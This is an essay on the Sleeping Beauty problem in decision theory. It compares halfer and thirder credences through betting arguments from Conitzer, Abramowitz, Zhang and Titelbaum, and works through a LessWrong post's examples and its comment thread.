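Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, reaches a similar result for bets that multiply Beauty's wealth. Abramowitz objects that someone who always maximised her expected wealth would stake all of it on favourable bets and eventually go bankrupt. The paper instead has Beauty follow the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. If she can bet on Tails at even odds each time she wakes, staking a fraction b of her wealth, she multiplies it by (1 − b) on Heads and by (1 + b)² on Tails. She finds that the best fraction is 1/3, whether she plans on Sunday with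 a credence of 1/2 in Heads or decides on waking with a credence of 1/3.

Suppose this Beauty accepts a bet only if, by her own credences, it raises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Write H and T for what the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth by on Heads and Tails, and h and t for what each awakening bet does. A thirder accepts the Sunday bet if HT > 1 and the awakening bet if ht² > 1. A Dutch book would need Hh < 1 and Tt² < 1. Multiplying the two acceptance conditions gives HTht² > 1, but multiplying the two Dutch book conditions gives HTht² < 1, so these bets can't form a Dutch book.

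A halfer who considers each awakening separately requires only ht > 1, which is too weak a condition. She would accept an awakening bet that adds 50% to her wealth on Heads and takes 33% on Tails, and a Sunday bet that takes 34% on Heads and doubles her wealth on Tails. Together they cost her about 1% on Heads and 10% on Tails.

Multiplying wealth adds to its logarithm, so Abramowitz's bets are additive in log wealth and the result has the same basis as Conitzer's. A halfer who counted both Tails bets would also require ht² > 1 and would be just as safe. *Sleeping Kelly* is a good answer to anyone who thinks the thirder's advantage depends on maximising expected dollars, but it gives no reason to prefer the thirder to the post's halfer.

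### When payoffs mislead

The restriction to additive games matters because in other games the right credences can lead to poor results. James Shaw had proposed a game in which Beauty wakes once on Heads and four times on Tails, and a thirder ends up with $200 when she could have averaged $250. Shaw took this as evidence against 1/3. Conitzer replied with a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin at all. Beauty wakes on three days, can't tell them apart, and presses Left or Right on each. Her total pay depends on how often she presses Right:

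| Times she presses Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her pay from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her pay from $0 to $100. Under CDT she therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although pressing Left every day would have paid $200. Nobody disputes her credence of 1/3 for each day, so her credences can't be the problem.

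Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99% Beauty plays the game above, and with probability 1% she gets $100 for each Left. A Beauty with the right credences still presses Right and averages $99. A Beauty who swaps the two probabilities presses Left and averages $201, even though her belief is absurd.

Conitzer doesn't claim that his theorem settles the argument about Beauty. He allows that some other natural class of games might favour halfers, though he doubts it. A halfer could also deny that Beauty, once awake, should still care about maximising her expected payoff as judged on Sunday.

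He also suggests removing that concern by giving Beauty her reward at once, in chocolate, and having her care only about the present awakening. She then has no reason to count what happens on the other day, even under EDT. If she can win 12 chocolates on Heads or lose 10 on Tails, a halfer should accept and a thirder should refuse. This is a serious problem for the claim that halfers and thirders always bet alike, because the post's halfer gets her odds by adding up both awakenings. But it doesn't show who is right, because the total across awakenings isn't a neutral test of Beauty's choice once she no longer cares about it.

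### Can a halfer rely on EDT?

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 by arguing that CDT doesn't suit this problem. One objection to using CDT here is that it normally applies when the other relevant factor is already fixed, like the money in Newcomb's boxes, whereas if it is Monday, Beauty hasn't yet made Tuesday's decision. This objection seems mistaken, because what matters to CDT is whether her present choice causes the other one, and it doesn't, whichever comes first.

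Zhang's second objection concerns the halfer who expects to lose whether she accepts or refuses the offer. Zhang argues that a rational Beauty who foresaw this would avoid the loss by refusing to take part in the experiment, or by demanding that it stop when she first heard the offer. Perhaps she would, but a defender of Hitchcock's argument can reply that if a person has to avoid harmless offers because she can't trust herself to decline them, something is wrong with her credences or her decision rule.

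In the third objection, Beauty wakes 100 times on Tails. She is then more likely to make different choices on different days, which should make CDT more suitable, but a CDT halfer who keeps accepting Hitchcock's bet loses far more. An EDT halfer refuses the bet however many times she wakes. But a CDT thirder also refuses it, since her credence in Heads here is only 1/101. The example therefore counts against combining CDT with a credence of 1/2, which thirders already reject.

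If Zhang is right about EDT, Briggs's Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT makes 1/2 the better credence to combine with it. But Conitzer has a Dutch book against anyone who follows EDT, halfer or thirder, and Zhang doesn't answer it. Conitzer's Dutch book uses a case similar to Technicolor Beauty, a variant in which the room changes colour between the two days.

In Conitzer's version Beauty always wakes on both days. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. She gets one bet before the experiment and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

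| Bet | If the second coin lands Grey | If it lands Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment, once | +$22 | −$20 |
| At each white or black awakening | −$24 | +$9 |
| Total if Beauty accepts every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

The first bet is worth $1 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes in a white room, three possibilities remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Halfers and thirders both assign 1/3 to each, so her credence in Opposite is 2/3. Under CDT the second bet is worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, so she refuses it. Under EDT she also reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would accept in a black one, so she values accepting at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. She takes the bet and loses $2 overall.

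The white room rules out one possibility, black then grey, which is the only case where accepting in a black room loses money. Her mistake is therefore to count her black-room bets only in cases where they win.

An EDT halfer could avoid this problem by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable when the two situations are exactly symmetrical. He adds that the researchers could have examined Beauty's brain beforehand and told her that room colour has no effect on her decisions. The problem also doesn't depend on amnesia. Two people who think alike and share a bank account could lose money on the same bets if one woke only in the white room and the other only in the black.

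The post's halfer can avoid the loss if she values whole plans using Sunday's probabilities. Accepting the second bet in both colours is worth 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3, so she refuses. But if she raises her credence in Opposite to 2/3 on seeing the white room and adds up her bets in both colours, she values the plan at $4 and accepts. In the original experiment the two methods give the same answer, because a halfer learns nothing about the coin when she wakes.

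## The post's own arguments against one third, and the replies

Because halfers and thirders can reach the same odds, *Beauty and the Bets* offers two other decisions in which a credence of 1/3 might lead Beauty to choose badly. In the first, she reconsiders a bet she made before the experiment. In the second, the colour of her room seems to be evidence about the coin.

### Reconsidering Sunday's bet

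Suppose Beauty bets $100 on Heads at even odds on Sunday, to be settled on Wednesday. Halfers and thirders agree that the bet is fair when she makes it, and a double halfer still thinks so when she wakes. A thirder gives Heads 1/3 on waking, so the bet then seems to be worth 1/3 × $100 − 2/3 × $100, or −$33.33. If the researchers offered to cancel it for $1, she would apparently have good reason to agree. But then she would agree in every experiment and lose the fee each time, since cancelling a fair bet gains her nothing on average.

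The post contrasts Beauty with an observer who makes the same bet and then finds her awake on his work day. If he works on one of the two days, picked at random, his credence in Heads also falls to 1/3, and he really should pay to cancel. Cancelling gives up a $100 win in a quarter of experiments and avoids a $100 loss in half of them, so it is worth an average of $25 per experiment.

Ape in the coat accepts that a thirder can find a reason not to pay. If one cancellation is enough, only one of her two Tails awakenings makes a difference, so she can count the $100 she would save on Tails as $50. Cancelling is then worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $100 = $0. Ape in the coat objects that waking up changes the value of a bet she has already made, and that the value must change back by Wednesday, when her credence in Heads before hearing the result is 1/2 again. The halfer's probabilities and utilities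 stay the same throughout.

One commenter replied that halfers also adjust their utilities, since they have to multiply the Tails payoff by the number of awakenings. Ape in the coat answered that utilities may differ between betting schemes but should stay fixed once the scheme is known. That distinction is fair, but the thirder can also keep her utilities fixed. The stakes of the bet are $100 for her on Sunday, at each awakening and on Wednesday. She instead halves the effect of her present answer to the researchers, because on Tails she may also cancel the bet on the other day.

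Ape in the coat thinks the trouble arises even if nobody offers to cancel, because the thirder will still regret her bet. This is close to an older objection based on the Reflection Principle, which requires anyone who is certain what credence she will have tomorrow to adopt it today. A thirder gives Heads 1/2 on Sunday, even though she knows she will give it 1/3 on Monday. Elga took this as a counterexample to the principle. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, doubts that the thirder violates any version of the principle worth keeping. His reason is that the objection considers only Monday, while Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday. If she could notice in her sleep on Tuesday that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of Heads. With that case included, her average credence over the two days is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as on Sunday.

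Another commenter suggested that a thirder should ask how likely Heads is on the day her answer counts. If only Monday's answer counts, she can decide as though it were Monday, give Heads 1/2, and see no reason to pay. Ape in the coat objected that she hasn't learned that it is Monday, so she can't use a probability that assumes it is. The commenter compared her reasoning to guessing a coin toss for a prize paid only if the coin lands Tails. You would guess Tails without believing the coin had landed Tails, because you can ignore the case in which your guess earns nothing. Ape in the coat gets the same result by setting the Heads payoff to zero, and the two methods are the same calculation.

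They are harder to apply when one agreement on either day is enough, because no particular day counts.

### When cancelling pays

Suppose that cancelling is free. If Beauty always cancels, or never does, she averages $0, so the post is right about fixed policies. Neither the post nor its commenters consider what happens if she cancels at random, with probability 1/2 at each awakening. On Heads she has one chance to cancel, and gives up her $100 win half the time. On Tails she has two chances, and avoids her $100 loss three-quarters of the time. Her average gain is

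1/2 × 3/4 × $100 − 1/2 × 1/2 × $100 = $12.50

She could pay $1 for each bet she cancelled and still gain about $11.88.

A thirder who follows CDT can derive this policy from her credences. If she expects to cancel at any other awakening with probability q, cancelling now is worth 2/3 × (1 − q) × $100 − 1/3 × $100. This is positive when q is below 1/2 and negative when q is above it, so she is indifferent only at q = 1/2, which is also the most profitable policy. If she expects never to cancel, she is therefore right to feel that she ought to. A double halfer can find the same policy by comparing averages over the whole experiment, so the example counts neither for nor against 1/3.

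### The bet in Technicolor Beauty

The post's second argument uses Technicolor Beauty, in which the room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. Titelbaum's *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008) used the case to defend 1/3, and so did Briggs. Ape in the coat thinks it shows that thirders ignore evidence.

At each awakening, the researchers offer Beauty a per-experiment bet on Tails at odds of 2:3, so that, for example, she wins $200 on Tails and loses $300 on Heads. (One commenter took 2:3 to mean paying $200 and getting $300 back, a profit of only $100. On those terms the policy described below breaks even.) If she always accepts, she averages 1/2 × $200 − 1/2 × $300 = −$50. According to the post, a thirder treats the colours as irrelevant and concludes that Beauty should always refuse.

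Beauty can do better by accepting only when the room is red. On Heads she sees red half the time, so she loses $300 in a quarter of experiments. On Tails she sees red on one of the two days, so she always wins $200. Her average gain per experiment is 1/2 × $200 − 1/4 × $300 = $25. Accepting only when the room is blue works equally well.

Ape in the coat attributes the profit to a change in credence. Beauty is certain to see red at some point on Tails but has only a 1/2 chance of seeing it on Heads. If she chose red in advance and then sees it, her credence in Heads should fall from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3, so the break-even odds are 1:2 even for a bet that pays once.

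But a thirder can reach the same policy without changing her credence. If she plans to refuse in blue rooms, accepting in a red one is worth 2/3 × $200 − 1/3 × $300, or $33.33. She has an average of 0.75 red awakenings per experiment (0.5 on Heads and 1 on Tails), so the policy earns an average of 0.75 × $33.33 = $25 per experiment. In a blue room, accepting would gain her nothing on Tails, because her acceptance in the red room is enough to place the bet, and would lose her $300 on Heads, so she refuses.

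A thirder who follows CDT would not settle on always refusing either. If she expects to refuse on the other day, accepting now is worth $33.33 whatever colour she sees. Ape in the coat allowed that thirders could probably find the right policy if asked about betting only in red, but said that nothing in their model hints at it. This calculation does hint at it. The post may be right that thirders tend to miss the policy, but its only evidence is Briggs's paper, which was not about this bet, and a commenter who admitted misreading the terms.

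### Evidence or settlement rule?

Beauty can make money from this bet even without colours. A LessWrong commenter worked out what happens if she accepts at random with probability p at each awakening. On Heads she places the bet with probability p, and on Tails with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so her average return in dollars is

1/2 × 200 × (2p − p²) − 1/2 × 300p = 50p − 100p²

The best choice is p = 1/4, which earns $6.25 per experiment. The random number carries no information about the coin. Beauty profits because Tails gives her two chances to place a bet she wants to place only if the coin landed Tails.

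Colours are better than random numbers because they coordinate her choices. With p = 1/4, she places the bet in 25% of Heads experiments and about 44% of Tails experiments. If she bets only in red rooms, these figures rise to 50% and 100%, because she accepts exactly once on Tails.

One way to tell whether the profit comes from the evidence or from the settlement rule is to keep the colours and change the rule. Here is the average return per experiment on the same bet:

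| Policy | One acceptance is enough | Every acceptance pays | Only Monday's answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always accept | −$50 | +$50 | −$50 |
| Accept only in red | +$25 | +$25 | −$25 |
| Accept with probability 1/4 | +$6.25 | +$12.50 | −$12.50 |

Betting only in red is the best policy in the first column, where one acceptance is enough. If every acceptance pays, Beauty should ignore the colour and always accept, and if only Monday's answer counts, she should always refuse. She sees the same colours in each case, but they are useful to her only under the first rule.

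The last column is also a problem for the post's halfer. When she has chosen red and sees it, her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. If she did not adjust the payoffs, she would value the bet at $33.33 and accept it, although accepting whenever she sees red loses an average of $25 per experiment. To avoid this mistake, she has to count the $200 win as $100, because on Tails the red day is Monday only half the time. This is much like the thirder's adjustment to Sunday's bet.

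### Rare events

In the post's other variant, the room has no colours, but Beauty has a coin of her own and tosses it several times at each awakening. Before the experiment she picks a particular sequence of results, C, which has probability p of coming up at any one awakening. On Heads she has one chance to see C and on Tails she has two, so the post's halfer updates on seeing it:

P(Heads | C) = p / (p + 2p − p²) = 1 / (3 − p)

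For a sequence of eight tosses, p is 1/256 and her credence in Heads falls to just over 1/3. If p is 1, she was certain to see C, so her credence stays at 1/2.

Ape in the coat distinguishes seeing a sequence Beauty picked in advance from seeing some sequence or other, which has probability 1. The distinction is a reply to the objection that Beauty should always update towards Tails, since some sequence always comes up and any particular sequence of eight tosses is rare.

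As a betting policy, however, waiting for C amounts to accepting at random with probability p. It earns the same 50p − 100p², so it doesn't work best with very rare events. On the bet above, waiting for a specific sequence of eight tosses earns about 19 cents per experiment, waiting for two Heads in a row (probability 1/4) earns $6.25, and waiting for an event with probability 1/2 earns nothing.

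### What does Beauty learn from the colour?

The bet therefore doesn't settle whether Beauty should change her credence when she sees red. In Titelbaum's original version, a friend rolls a die on Sunday night. If the result is odd, he leaves a red paper for Beauty to see on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, and if it is even he reverses them. When Beauty wakes and sees red, she can refer to today as "the red paper day". She has learned that she is awake on that day, which she wasn't sure of on Sunday. This was certain if the coin landed Tails and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed Heads, so her credence in Heads becomes 1/3.

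Titelbaum then extends this to the original problem. Before Beauty looks at the paper, she knows that she will see either red or blue, but not both, and that either would leave her with a credence of 1/3, so her credence must already be 1/3. Since the friend's promise shouldn't affect her opinion of the coin, her credence should also be 1/3 without any papers.

A halfer can block the argument by giving Heads 1/2 in the original problem and 1/3 after seeing a paper. Titelbaum thinks this makes trivial details matter far too much. A fly buzzing into the room, or a cough in the middle of a question, would lower Beauty's credence in Heads unless she was certain it would happen at her other awakening too. Briggs makes a similar objection to the Halfer Rule, which tells Beauty to rule out possible worlds that conflict with her evidence and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. If Beauty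 tossed a coin ten times whenever she woke, this rule would bring her credence in Heads close to 1/3 whatever sequence she saw.

*Titelbaum’s Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* (2015) argues that Titelbaum's method gives the halfer's answer to a slightly altered version of the puzzle, and that the change is too small to justify a different answer.

Zhang objects to the step from the two colours to the original problem. Beauty sees both colours on Tails, so "she sees red" and "she sees blue" overlap. Each has probability 3/4, for a total of 1.5, so two conditional credences of 1/3 don't imply an overall credence of 1/3. Zhang puts the figures into Bayes' theorem and gets a probability of 1/2 for Heads.

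This is correct if the events concern what Beauty sees at some point in the experiment. But the 1/2 that Zhang recovers is the probability before Beauty sees a colour, and the 3/4 was calculated from it. Titelbaum's extension is about what she will see at this awakening, when she can't see both colours. The dispute over sample spaces is also about whether Beauty can have credences about "this awakening".

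Ape in the coat also has to explain why a Beauty who gives Heads 1/3 after red and 1/3 after blue doesn't always end up at 1/3. In the post's account, she observes a colour, in the sense that matters for probability, only if she chose it beforehand. If she chose red and the room is blue, or if she chose neither colour, she has observed only "red or blue", and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

Another halfer objected in the comments that this ignores some of Beauty's total evidence, since someone who planned to look out for red still notices when she is in a blue room. The commenter also imagined the researchers suppressing her memory of the choice until after she had looked at the walls, so that she saw the colour before remembering which one was supposed to count. Ape in the coat replied that Beauty isn't ignoring anything, because "blue" was never among the events she could observe.

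The replies in the comments are inconsistent with this rule. When asked about a Beauty who chose red and sees blue, Ape in the coat said that her probability of a red room appearing at some point in the experiment falls from 3/4 to 1/2. It should stay at 3/4 if she has observed only "red or blue", which was certain, or fall to 2/3 if she has learned that a blue room appears in the experiment. She would get 1/2 if she treated her awakening as drawn at random from those in the experiment, but Ape in the coat rejects that assumption in the series.

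### Conitzer's two coins

A second commenter brought up an example from Conitzer's paper. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of the first awakening. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday, then show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart. If she sees Heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

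Conitzer thinks the answer is obviously 1/2, since seeing one fair coin reveals nothing about whether the other matches it. The Halfer Rule gives 1/3. If Beauty sees Heads, she can rule out two Tails, which leaves three equally likely results, and the coins match in only one of them. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees Tails. So she knows on Sunday that her credence will fall to 1/3 either way. She also knows that it will return to 1/2 if someone then tells her which day it is, although she won't have slept or forgotten anything in between. A thirder's credence in a match stays at 1/2, because two of the four possible awakenings at which Beauty sees Heads belong to the case where both coins landed Heads.

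Ape in the coat first defended 1/3, comparing it to an ordinary case where someone tells you how one of two coins landed without saying which. The commenter pointed out that the answer depends on how the person picked the coin. A report of Heads leaves the probability that the coins match at 1/2 if the person picked at random, but lowers it to 1/3 if they were answering the question "Is there at least one Heads?" The commenter also simplified the example by having Beauty toss a coin herself each day. Ape in the coat then agreed that the answer is 1/2 if she simply tosses the coin and looks, but held that it is 1/3 if she chose Tails beforehand and Tails comes up.

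To support this, Ape in the coat proposed a per-experiment bet that the coins differ. Suppose the bet wins or loses $100 and Beauty accepts only when she sees Tails. She wins when the coins differ, half the time, and loses when both land Tails, a quarter of the time, so she averages $25. But when both land Tails, she accepts twice and loses $100 only once. If each acceptance counted as a separate bet, she would lose $200 in that case and average $0, as she should if seeing Tails were no evidence about whether the coins match.

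Conitzer suggests that a halfer could instead treat her awakening as randomly selected from all those she actually has. In the two-coin case, she is then certain to see Heads if both coins landed Heads and has a 1/2 chance of seeing it if they differ, so if she sees Heads, her credence that the coins match is 1/2. But if the researchers let her sleep through any day whose coin landed Tails, the same method gives 1/3 when she wakes and sees Heads. A halfer who uses it must accept that her credence on seeing Heads depends on whether the researchers would have woken her to see Tails.
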